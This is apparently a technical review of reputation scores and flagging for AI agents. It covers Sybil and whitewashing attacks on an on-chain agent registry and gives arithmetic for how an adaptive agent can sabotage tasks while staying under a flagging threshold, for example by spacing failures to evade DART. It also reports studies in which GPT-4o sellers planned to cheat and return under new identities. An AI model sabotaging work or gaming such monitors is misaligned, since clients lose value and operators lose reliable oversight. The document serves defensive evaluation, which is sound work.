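In a *Sybil attack*, one party acts through many identities, called Sybils, that appear independent. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new address.

A new address usually needs currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers under common control:

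1. For each reviewer, find the address that first sent it the blockchain's own currency.
2. Find that address's first funder, and follow the trail back to its root.
3. Group the reviewers whose trails share a root, including reviewers on different chains.

Some groups of reviewers behaved suspiciously. On BSC, one funder was linked to 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of the ratings on that chain. Nearly three-quarters of these reviewers' ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

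The suspected reviewers' effect on scores varied by chain. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the suspected ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, raised them by 9 on BSC and hardly changed them on Base. Deliberate slander could explain the pattern on BSC, but automated ratings of 70 would have the same effect if other reviewers there gave higher ratings.

The method can also group strangers together. Two people who withdraw currency from the same exchange to new addresses may share a first funder, and tracing the funds further back makes such coincidences more likely. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but they don't report excluding exchange wallets. They also don't report testing the method on reviewers whose real owners are known, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

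On Base, 770 ratings came with a declared proof of payment. Suspected reviewers submitted 92.6% of these, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof means little because nobody checks it. But 669 of those declarations refer to real payments. The suspected reviewers may have paid themselves or copied the details of other people's payments, or they may have been real customers whom the method wrongly grouped.

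Common control also doesn't prove deception. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings given to the first 10,000 agents. Almost all of them had labels about trust or "liveness", and Liu attributes such concentration to automated monitoring. A company that ran the same checks from ten addresses would look like a group of Sybils, even if every rating was accurate.

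The method also misses some Sybils. An attacker can evade it by funding each address from a different exchange, and the main count excludes smart contracts, so it omits the 80 addresses on Base, the clearest case in the study. The figures for suspected reviewers are therefore best read as a rough measure of coordination. Even without them, the low fees and missing evidence would be enough reason not to use the raw average.

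### Whitewashing and the sale of identities

Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) list three strategic threats to reputation systems: dishonest or careless feedback, Sybil attacks and *whitewashing*, which is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Whitewashing requires no false ratings. If the example system compares an agent's score with τ only after 20 tasks, a Byzantine agent that registers again after every 19 tasks is never flagged. Each new identity would cost about 50 cents at the gas use that *DART* measured and the prices assumed earlier.

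Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used a simple model to work out how much harm results when players can change their names. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the complete, accurate history of every identifier, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old player with a new name.

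If players can't change identifiers, they can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against someone who broke the rules in the previous round. If new identifiers are free, a cheat simply returns as a newcomer. Players can still cooperate most of the time by making newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Starting again then costs about as much as cheating gains. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

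1 − α/(2 − α),

which is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better. They assume that α is below 0.3, that each player rarely errs, and that the population is large enough for somebody to make a mistake in nearly every round. Without mistakes, the players could trust newcomers and punish them only after a round in which someone had cheated. With a mistake in nearly every round, they would be punishing newcomers almost all the time. Newcomers therefore have to be worse off than veterans, or players would gain by cheating and restarting under new identities.

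The model assumes an accurate history, so distrust of newcomers is necessary even when nobody lies in a rating. For an operator taking on new agents, discounts for their first clients transfer value from one party to another, while a slow start with low-stakes work wastes some of it. The slow start may still be worth the waste for flagging, because it produces evidence about the agent that the players in the model don't need, since they already have perfect records.

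An entry fee can replace dues, but not if participants differ in wealth. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones, so any fee high enough to deter the rich shuts out the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one identifier per person for each community. It signs the certificate without seeing the identifier, like signing a paper in a sealed envelope through carbon paper. In the model, this restores full cooperation and keeps people's names private.

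For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, since one company can legitimately run thousands of agents. A bad record could then count against all of an owner's agents. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) studies a similar approach for online communities, including "soulbound" tokens that their holders can't transfer.

The owner of a Byzantine agent can also buy an ERC-8004 identity with a good record. Suppose the purchased identity has 180 successes in 200 tasks. If the new agent fails half its tasks, its Beta score without decay will fall below 0.7 only after about 200 more tasks, including 100 failures. The CUSUM test would flag it after about 13 tasks on average.

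Liu recorded 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents, all within about two weeks of registration. Most of these transfers may not have been sales of reputation, since the agents had had little time to earn one. Xiong and colleagues found that platforms often register identities in bulk and hand them out. One account, associated with a platform called Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

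Being able to sell a good name can also give an owner who is about to leave a reason to keep behaving well, according to work by the economist Steven Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick cite. An operator could preserve some of that incentive by showing the old record but starting a new score when the identity changes owners. This would fail if the seller handed over the private key instead of transferring the token, because the blockchain would show no change of owner.

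### What is proved about Sybil-proof scores

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score is Sybil-proof. They model agents as nodes in a fixed network and ratings as the links between them. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabelling the nodes leaves reputations unchanged. The plain average is symmetric because it treats every reviewer alike.

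The result holds because an attacker can copy the whole network by creating one fake identity for each real agent and having the fakes rate one another exactly as the real agents do. If the two halves differ only in their labels, a symmetric score must give the best fake the same reputation as the best real agent. This assumes that identities are free and unlimited, and that the score depends only on the ratings.

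A score can avoid this result by starting from someone trusted. EigenTrust starts from its pre-trusted peers, and Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from a starting node are Sybil-proof. A score that uses only results checked by the operator also avoids it, because it doesn't use outsiders' ratings, but it assumes the operator is honest.

A trusted starting point isn't always enough to stop an attacker from profiting from fake identities. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, consider networks in which agents do work for one another and each agent keeps its own scores. One possible score measures how much trust can flow through the network from the observer to another agent. Under this score, no fake identity can score higher than the attacker that created it. But if the attacker has earned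 a score of 10, each of 1,000 fakes may also score 10, and an honest agent might do work for all of them. AgentValve's capacity limits prevent this.

Stannat and colleagues also revisit an earlier impossibility theorem by Seuken and Parkes. It covers any score with three properties:

- Agents that have never interacted with anyone don't affect other agents' scores.
- Relabelling the other agents doesn't change how the observer scores them.
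- A single chain of reported work between the observer and an agent gives that agent a positive score.

According to the theorem, an attacker can always use a fake identity to obtain work without doing any in return. Stannat and colleagues object that the attacker must first do some real work for an honest agent. They call an attack strongly beneficial if it requires no work or if adding fakes makes the gain grow without limit relative to the work done. Under this definition the theorem no longer holds, and Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Stannat and colleagues then prove new impossibility results for scores that respond too readily to added reports, and propose requirements for a resistant score. Their definitions count only what the attacker's identities gain, so they don't cover slander against a competitor.

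Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system can't be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the harm from each malicious user. A user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users. The total harm one party can do presumably still depends on how many identities it can obtain.

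### Remedies for false ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme ratings. The table gives results for the median assuming that each agent's 20 genuine ratings are all equal.

| Attack | False ratings needed with the average | With the median |
|---|---|---|
| Push the honest agent below 90 | 2 | 20 |
| Push the honest agent below 50 | 19 | 20 |
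| Lift the bad agent to 50 | 4 | 20 |
| Lift the bad agent to 90 | 100 | 21 |

The median protects much better against slander at a high threshold, but it makes a very high score easier to fake. It also doesn't suit pass-or-fail results, because an agent that fails 40% of its tasks has a perfect median. Once false ratings outnumber genuine ones, the false ones determine the median. If Xiong's estimates are even roughly correct, false ratings are already the majority on BSC and Base.

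Limiting how many times a reviewer can rate the same agent stops the simplest abuse. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. If each reviewer could rate an agent only once, the large group on BSC would have contributed about 2,800 ratings instead of 21,863. But this limit would not have removed any ratings from the group of 80 addresses on Base, because each address rated ten different agents.

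Capping each funder's influence would have limited that group, but it can also make slander easier. Suppose an honest agent's 20 clients got their currency from five exchanges, and the system counts each exchange as one reviewer. The agent then has five ratings instead of 20, and one zero from a sixth source lowers its average from 95 to 79. An attacker who knows the rule can also get around it by paying for withdrawals from several exchanges. Shared funding is therefore a good reason to investigate a group of reviewers, but not to merge them automatically.

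Proof of payment works better against slander than against false praise. A competitor must buy two jobs from an honest agent to leave it two false zeros, and the signed outputs from those jobs can later show whether the complaints were true. But the owner of a bad agent can pay it from another address, praise it, and get the money back, minus any platform fee. At $5 per job, 100 perfect ratings would require $500 in payments, but with a 2% fee they would cost the owner only $10.

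The registry would also have to check the payment itself. Xiong and colleagues suggest confirming that the money reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the rating. This is currently difficult because several agents may share a wallet and some platforms collect payments in a common account. All but one of the 669 payments they traced on Base went to the same escrow address.

Another option is to require a deposit with each rating, which the reviewer loses if a dispute shows that the rating was false. Suppose a competitor gains $200 by getting an honest agent restricted, two ratings of zero are enough to do it, and half of all false ratings lead to a lost deposit. The competitor would lose one deposit on average, so each deposit would have to exceed $200 to make the attack unprofitable. Few clients would risk that much to complain about a $5 job, so the system would lose many of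 the honest complaints that flagging depends on. A smaller deposit combined with proof of payment seems more practical.

Software can also search the ratings for signs of collusion. *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures* (Marcianò, 2022) describes a method that treats two agents as suspects if they trust each other highly and about equally while the other agents trust them little. The last condition protects honest partners who trust each other. In a constructed example with 12 agents, the first two conditions picked out seven, and the third correctly reduced these to the four colluders. A single example is little evidence that the method works in general. The method would also miss a ring in which A praises B, B praises C and C praises A, as well as fake clients that nobody rates.

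Even with these remedies, client ratings alone are not safe enough to trigger a flag. An operator can still respond to a sudden run of bad ratings by giving the agent planted tasks. An honest agent would almost always pass them, so an attacker who posts false bad ratings would mostly just waste some of the operator's testing budget. False praise is harder to counter this way because it produces no warning, so the operator also has to test some agents with excellent ratings.

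## Agents that adapt their behaviour to the score

Even if every rating is honest and every owner has only one identity, a Byzantine agent can avoid a flag by tracking its own score and misbehaving only when the score will stay above the flagging threshold.

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, sort attacks into five classes: self-promotion, slander, whitewashing, denial of service (which stops the system from calculating or delivering scores) and orchestrated attacks, which combine several methods. Planned misconduct has no class of its own. The survey puts "traitors", which earn a good record honestly and then abuse it, under whitewashing, and groups that take turns under orchestrated attacks. Four patterns matter most for flagging:

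- In an *on-off attack*, an agent alternates good and bad behaviour so that its score stays acceptable. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) points out that this exploits the tolerance that systems need for honest errors.
- In a *value-imbalance attack*, an agent does small jobs honestly and cheats on large ones.
- In an *oscillation attack*, one team of agents misbehaves while another rebuilds its scores, and then they swap.
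- An agent can also make small errors that pass the usual checks, such as writing "at least" for "more than" in a program.

*A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) adds that an agent can cheat just before it leaves the market, when it no longer needs its reputation, or during the delay before bad results lower its score.

### How much bad work a threshold tolerates

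Suppose an operator averages an agent's results over a window of tasks and flags the agent if the average is below τ. Let g be the agent's average score on tasks it does properly, b its average on tasks it does badly, and x the share it does badly. Its overall average is (1 − x)g + xb, so it avoids a flag as long as

x ≤ (g − τ)/(g − b).

In the example system, the operator flags agents with six or more failures in 20 tasks, so the lowest average that passes is 15/20, or 0.75. An agent that makes honest mistakes at the usual 10% rate has an average score of g = 0.9 on the tasks it doesn't sabotage. If its sabotaged tasks fail outright, their average score, b, is 0. The agent can therefore sabotage 0.15/0.9 of its tasks, or one in six, indefinitely, by counting its failures and stopping the sabotage when it reaches five.

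A more capable agent can sabotage a larger share of its tasks, up to a quarter if it never makes honest mistakes. Partial credit also helps the attacker. If bad work earns half marks, the limit for the agent with a g of 0.9 rises from 17% to 38%. If bad work scores at least τ, there is no limit.

A longer window allows a stricter threshold. Flagging agents with 35 or more failures in 200 tasks would affect fewer than one honest agent in 1,000 and limit deliberate failures to about 8% of tasks. But the longer window takes longer to react, so the operator still needs the short one.

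CUSUM has a similar weakness. With the increments and limit used earlier, an agent can fail four tasks in a row, which brings its total to 6.44, just under the limit of 6.86. Eleven successes then bring the total back to zero, and the agent can start again.

The usual remedy for on-off attacks is to make the score fall faster than it rises, as the 2014 streaming scheme does. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) similarly slows the growth of trust, so that a few good results can't earn a high score. This helps, but it also flags more honest agents. If the example's operator used a plain average with τ at 0.7 and counted each failure three times, an agent could fail at most 12.5% of its tasks over the long run without being flagged, instead of 30%. But three failures in 20 tasks would then be enough for a flag, and about a third of honest agents have at least that many.

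Agents can get around the limit on each agent by taking turns at sabotage. If six agents work on the same project and each sabotages one task in six, they can arrange for one of them to be sabotaging something at all times. Together they would have 30 failures in 120 tasks, when honest agents would average 12. But the operator has to know which six agents' records to combine. About 32 of the 990 honest agents have exactly five failures in 20 tasks by chance, and any six of them would also total 30. Longer records also help here, because honest agents rarely fail this often in many successive windows.

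### Weighting tasks by value

A score that counts every task equally does not limit how much money an agent can lose its clients. Suppose an agent completes 95 tasks worth €10 each correctly and sabotages five worth €1,000 each. Its success rate is 95%, above the 90% average for honest agents, but it has spoiled 84% of the value of its work. Weighting each task by its value lowers the score to 950/5,950, or 0.16. The formula above then limits the share of value the agent can spoil, rather than the share of tasks.

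However, the score depends almost entirely on a few large jobs. About 8% of honest agents with the same mix of work would fail two of the five large jobs and fall below 0.7.

Capping the weight is a reasonable compromise. If no job counts as more than €100, only about 0.1% of honest agents fall below 0.7, while the agent that sabotages all five large jobs scores 0.66 and is flagged. It could still sabotage four of them and score 0.72. The weight should also reflect the damage an agent could do, which may be much more than the price of the job, for example when a €10 task gives an agent access to a customer database.

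### Why a score cannot foresee the first betrayal

Suppose two agents have each completed 200 tasks with the same results, but one is honest and the other plans to steal from its next client. Any score computed from their records would be the same for both, so no threshold could flag one without the other. A clean record is good evidence that an agent isn't careless, but it doesn't make it less likely that the agent is waiting for a chance to steal.

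*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated such "sleeper agents", which behaved well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. The system identified them sooner when the penalty was steeper, and the paper concludes that they gained no long-term advantage. An agent could still profit, however, if a single theft were worth more than the reputation it lost.

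An operator can estimate when an agent would profit from stealing. If an agent earns a profit of €2 per job and expects another 1,000 jobs, its reputation is worth at most €2,000, so it would gain from any theft larger than that. Keeping the value of each job well below this amount removes most of the incentive. But an agent about to leave has no future profit to lose. Human sellers behave similarly. A study cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left.

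### MiniRep: checking the current answer as well as the record

*MiniRep*, published in September 2026, tries to limit the damage from a betrayal by judging each answer before using it. It applies to systems that combine several agents' answers to the same question. In one of its examples, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If the system weights votes only by past performance, the three can outvote the seven.

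The researchers tested seven attacks:

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimised coordinated | Search for the wrong answer that would do the most damage |
| Diverse collusion | Submit different responses that support the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Behave well for 30 tasks, then attack on every task |
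| Adaptive | Behave well for 30 tasks, then only some of them attack at a time |
| Arithmetic operator | Change one arithmetic operation in an honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or constant in an honest answer |

For each question, MiniRep works as follows:

1. It estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with the others and from the verdict of a small language model. A second small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. The system blocks the most suspicious answers, up to three out of ten.
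2. It multiplies each agent's historical weight by a factor that depends on the current answer. A blocked answer of median quality keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight.
3. It limits the total weight of agents that share a model. Three equally weighted copies count as at most 1.11 agents.
4. It chooses seven of the ten agents, from at least three model groups if possible, and combines their answers by weight.
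5. It updates the records. An agent whose answer was blocked as suspicious goes into a cooldown for three tasks, with its weight cut sharply. Once it has given three acceptable answers in a row, its record of suspicion fades faster.

The main experiments used 100 tasks from each of three datasets: MATH (competition problems), GoEmotions (labelling the emotions in a text) and HumanEval Pro (programming). Three of the ten agents were malicious. Four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents to corrupt and seven attacks gave 112 attack conditions per dataset. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, including majority voting, the Beta score and EigenTrust.

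| Measure (%) | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| GoEmotions, all labels correct | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, with partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| HumanEval Pro, programs that pass | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

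On MATH, MiniRep had the best score in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. The conditions all reuse the same 100 problems, so they are not independent tests. On the other datasets, without an attack, MiniRep did slightly better on one measure and worse on two.

The MATH result is also weak evidence of resistance to attack. MiniRep lost 4.80 percentage points when the attacks began, while the Beta score lost 0.88, so MiniRep's lead shrank from 11.5 points to 7.6. Most of its advantage came from choosing better answers in general, which is useful but doesn't show resistance to attack. When all the agents ran on weak models, Beta was slightly ahead under attack.

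The evidence on betrayal is better in programming. With a mix of seven agents on strong models and three on weak ones, the on-off attack cut the success rate of majority voting from 83% to between 45% and 48%, depending on which agents were malicious. MiniRep stayed at 81% or 82%, one to three points above the best other method. However, the attack never switches off again once it starts, so it tests only a lasting betrayal. The experiments didn't include an agent that attacked, waited out the three-task cooldown and attacked again, which might do better.

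MiniRep would also be a poor source of flags. Its detector caught only about 10% of malicious answers on HumanEval Pro and about 35% on MATH, where it also wrongly picked out about 9% of the other answers. At the MATH rates, if one answer in 100 were malicious, as when every Byzantine agent in the example system attacks on every task, only about 4% of the answers it picked out would be attacks. MiniRep can still work because it only needs to reduce the influence of bad answers and doesn't have to prove who is malicious.

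The method assumes that identities persist, so it doesn't deal with whitewashing. It also requires knowing which agents share a model, and an owner who misreported the model could get around the cap. The paper doesn't test several rounds of debate or attackers with full access to the screening models.

### Language-model agents that exploit reputation

Language-model agents can recognise these opportunities without being told to cheat. Lei and colleagues simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, an older model. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying.

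When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the end of the market. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, 23% to exploit value imbalance and 16% to exploit the delay in ratings. On average, 45.8 sales per run were counterfeit, about 13% of the total. But buyers had so much money that they bought every product, whatever the seller's rating, so sellers lost no sales by having a bad reputation. The experiment therefore shows that agents will cheat when ratings have no consequences, but it does not show that ratings with consequences would fail.

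*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which a bad reputation did reduce sales. Four language models wrote product listings for competing merchants, and the platform's only evidence was customer complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round in which a merchant's reputation fell, a program added a note to that merchant's prompt about watching its reputation and sales. The merchants then invented fewer product features but started again once their reputations recovered, an on-off pattern that nobody had planned. When the merchants kept the note in memory for the rest of the run, the share of invented features settled at 16% and 20% for the two models that had lied most.

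Yang and colleagues also calculated how much a perfectly calculating merchant could get away with. The platform ignores complaints up to a margin m above the rate f that honest merchants receive. If misled buyers complain at rate d, the merchant can hide a share of fabrication equal to

m × f/(d − f).

This is the earlier formula with complaints in place of scores. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform tolerates 7.5%, so m is 0.5. The merchant can mislead about 4.5% of buyers without a penalty if 60% of misled buyers complain, and about 17% if only 20% do. In this example, collecting complaints more reliably therefore does more to protect buyers than adjusting the penalty.

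The models were bad at this calculation. When told to stay just inside the tolerated range, they invented between 47% and 77% of the features they added, and their reputations collapsed. This is weak reassurance, because the models were small or old, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the counting for them.

### Random audits and deposits

An audit is a thorough check of a finished task, for example by an expert who reads code that has already passed its tests. It can catch small errors that routine checks miss, which lowers b in the formula. The operator should choose which tasks to audit after delivery, so the agent can't do careful work only on those.

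Random audits work well against repeated misconduct. If the operator audits 10% of tasks and audits always detect sabotage, an agent that sabotages ten tasks has a 35% chance of escaping detection, and one that sabotages 29 has less than a 5% chance. But an agent that commits a single large theft has a 90% chance of escaping, so it makes sense to audit a small random share of low-value jobs and most or all of the high-value ones.

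A deposit makes even a single betrayal costly. As with fines, the deposit times the chance of losing it has to exceed the extra profit from cheating. In Lei's market, cheating earned an extra $2 and the deposit was $8, so honesty was more profitable once buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. When sellers could attach such deposits to their products, counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Under simulated pressure from a price war, though, there were 8.0 counterfeit sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The deposits were voluntary, so a seller could still cheat on products without one. An operator should therefore require deposits for all valuable jobs.

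Deposits and audits work best together. If the operator audits 5% of jobs, the deposit would have to exceed €20,000 to deter a €1,000 theft, and few owners could afford that. If the operator audits half of the jobs worth €1,000, the deposit only has to exceed €2,000.

Honest mistakes make deposits harder to use. If an agent fails 10% of its jobs and loses a €2,000 deposit whenever an audit finds a failure, auditing half of its jobs costs an honest owner an average of €100 per job. An agent should therefore risk its full deposit only for clear breaches, such as signing a payment above the agreed limit. For poor work, it is more reasonable to require a refund and lower the agent's score by an amount weighted by value.

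Like fines, deposits don't deter someone who has hijacked another company's agent. An audit after an irreversible payment comes too late to stop it. The operator therefore needs a check before the agent takes any irreversible action, however good the agent's score is.

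## Testing a flagging system before relying on it

The error rates in the example system depend on invented failure rates. Before relying on flags, an operator needs to measure error rates by running the system on agents whose behaviour they already know.

### Choosing the test agents

Every test agent needs one of three labels before the run starts: honest, faulty or adversarial. Lee and colleagues call every agent that isn't adversarial "honest", so a flag on a badly configured agent would be a false positive under their definition. The same flag would be correct under the wider definition of "Byzantine", which includes faulty agents. With three labels, readers can count false positives under either definition.

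Some of the honest agents in the test should be ones the system is likely to flag by mistake, such as agents that take only hard jobs, depend on an unreliable data supplier, or work in an unusual way. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a detector that looks for agents whose messages don't fit the group's. One of its test questions asked for the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. Some honest agents calculated the probability, and the detector treated them as outliers. Some malicious agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible doubts, for instance that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway.

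Test tasks should come from the operator's own logs and keep the real mix of easy and hard work. A long enough run will produce some unlucky honest agents, so the test doesn't need to add them deliberately.

The test should include several types of attacker, and at least one should know the formula, the threshold and its own current score. MiniRep's seven attacks are a good start. The attackers should also vary in speed. Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations with no attacker, 100 with an attacker that took 100 steps to reach its full rate of sabotage, and 100 with one that took 800. At the least sensitive of three alarm settings, the slow attack looked almost the same as no attack. They were able to do so many runs because they replaced the language model with a simple function, after checking that it gave qualitatively similar results. An operator could do the same for the large test and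 confirm the main results with real agents.

The operator should choose the threshold τ using one set of agents and measure the error rates on another. A threshold tends to separate honest agents from Byzantine ones better on the scores used to choose it than in deployment.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of Byzantine agents flagged within a fixed number of tasks, for each type of attack |
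| Delay | Number of tasks from the first bad act to the flag |
| False positives | Share of honest agents flagged within a fixed number of tasks, for each kind of honest agent |
| Damage before the flag | Value of the bad work that clients accepted before the flag |
| Quality of evidence | Share of flags that an outsider can confirm from the evidence package alone |

Many papers report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen Byzantine agent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A high AUC doesn't guarantee accurate flags. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) simulated 100 traffic lights, each with its own agent, and made ten of the agents Byzantine. For two kinds of attack, the AUC was 0.982, but when the detector flagged the ten most suspicious agents, on average only 7.6 to 7.8 of them were Byzantine. The test also gave the detector the number of agents to flag, which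 an operator wouldn't know in advance. For two other kinds of attack, the average AUC was 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

An average detection delay is misleading if it leaves out the attackers that the system never caught. A system that flags half of the attackers after ten tasks and misses the rest has an average delay of ten tasks. If it also caught the other half after 50 tasks, the average would rise to 30, although the system would be better. The share of attackers flagged within 10, 20, 50 and 100 tasks is a clearer measure.

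Measuring **false positives** requires runs without any attack. *AgentShield* (2026), which sets traps for hijacked agents, ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each and reported the false-alarm rate with a 95% confidence interval. If none of the 485 runs had raised an alarm, the upper limit of the interval would have been 0.8%. However, five runs of the same task aren't five independent tests. If the repeats always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 97 and the upper limit would be 3.8%.

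A flag raised after the harm is of little use, however short the delay. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the run was left when their detector raised a flag. In their attack, several poisoned tools each hide one encrypted fragment of a harmful program, and an outside step assembles and runs it at the end. Once the first fragment had entered the system, the detector flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left. It wrongly flagged about 1% of the runs that contained no fragments. For agents that make payments, the equivalent measure is the share of attackers flagged before their first large transfer.

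**Quality of evidence.** *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites a benchmark in which every agent framework lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace causes, even in normal operation. A tester can plant failures with known causes and check whether the evidence package contains the records that reveal those causes.

The response to a flag needs its own test. When Murimi's system cut flagged traffic lights off from their neighbours, traffic became significantly worse in one condition. The tester should also measure whether the remaining agents still produce correct work. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) counts a task as complete if the agents deliver any final output, right or wrong, so a high completion rate wouldn't show that their work is correct.

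### DART's experiment

*DART*, published in September 2026, reports most of these measures. It doesn't flag agents by their reputation score. Instead, it gives each finished task an anomaly score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse:

B = 0.30(1 − s) + 0.25(1 − q) + 0.25(1 − V) + 0.10(1 − M) + 0.10D

Here, s is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, q is GPT-4o's rating of the output's quality, and V is the result of checks such as test cases. M measures how well the agent's skills match the task, and D measures how late the result was. Good, punctual work by a well-matched agent scores about 0.02, and a complete failure delivered on time scores about 0.81. DART averages the scores of the agent's last five tasks and permanently quarantines the agent if the average reaches 0.65.

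In the experiment, 19 honest agents and three malicious ones worked on tasks such as database queries and shell commands for 150 rounds. The attacks began in round 30.

| Malicious agent | Share of tasks sabotaged | Quarantined in round | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 100% | 32 | 2 |
| Alpha | 70% | 41 | 11 |
| Gamma | 60% | 50 | 20 |

DART quarantined no honest agents. The task success rate was 100% before the attack, 87.6% in rounds 30 to 64, and 99.8% afterwards. The 87.6% understates the damage because it includes 14 rounds after the last attacker was gone, which was after round 50. If those 14 rounds went as well as the later ones, the success rate with attackers present was about 79%. DART's checks on individual outputs, which don't depend on flagging agents, stopped 99.3% of corrupted outputs from reaching later steps.

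In a separate simulation, widening the window from 3 to 20 tasks raised the average delay in catching attackers from 6.1 to 48.0 rounds. A cut-off of 0.35 caught attackers after 7.3 rounds but wrongly quarantined 13.2% of honest agents. Cut-offs of 0.55 or more quarantined no honest agents, but the delay rose to as much as 15.7 rounds. The paper doesn't state how many runs these averages cover.

### How many agents a test needs

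A test with 19 honest agents can't show that false positives are rare. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n independent honest agents all avoid a flag is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If the true false-flag rate were about 15%, a test of 19 honest agents would still have a 5% chance of producing no false flags. DART's result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 15%, or about 150 wrong flags among the example system's 990 honest agents. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 honest agents with no false flags, or 473 with one.

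The same calculation applies to detection. A system that catches three out of three attackers could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, and DART tested only one attacker of each kind. Catching 59 out of 59 would show a rate above 95%.

These figures assume independent agents, so testing 299 copies of one model isn't enough. They also apply only to runs as long as the test. DART's description suggests that each round handles one task. If so, its honest agents averaged fewer than eight tasks each, and the test would provide little evidence about an agent that does hundreds.

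Precision also depends on the share of agents that are attackers (the base-rate effect). If DART caught every attacker and had a false-positive rate of 1%, its precision would be 94% with three attackers among 22 agents, but only 50% with ten among 1,000.

### What DART's cut-off would miss

The rest of this assessment is arithmetic based on DART's published formulas, not an experiment. Suppose an agent sabotages three of every five tasks in a steady pattern. Every window contains three complete failures and two good results, with an average of about 0.50. Even if all the sabotaged work were also very late, the average would rise only to about 0.55, so DART would never quarantine the agent.

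Gamma also sabotaged 60% of its tasks, and DART caught it. If Gamma chose those tasks at random, any five tasks in a row had a 34% chance of including at least four sabotaged ones, just enough to reach the 0.65 cut-off. An attacker that knows the rule could avoid being flagged by spacing its sabotage evenly, at three tasks in every five. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would catch this pattern, but the attacker could then sabotage two tasks in five and average about 0.34.

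The steady attacker's reputation would fall, but this would only weakly reduce the work DART gives it. If the three parts of DART's allocation formula have equal weight, an agent with a reputation of zero still gets about four-fifths as much work as an otherwise identical agent at 0.75. In the experiment, the attackers received 12.4% of all tasks in rounds 1 to 50, more than the roughly 11% they would have received if DART had shared the work equally among the agents not yet in quarantine.

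The main limit, which *DART* acknowledges, is that its three attackers don't represent fully adaptive ones. *DART* says an attacker who understood the scoring could mix good and bad work to stay below the threshold, and leaves testing such an attacker to future work.

The cut-off could also permanently quarantine honest agents. An honest agent that takes only hard jobs and fails 40% of them has a 9% chance of failing at least four of any given five. Over 50 tasks, it would have at least a 60% chance of permanent quarantine. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because almost every task succeeded when no attacker was present.

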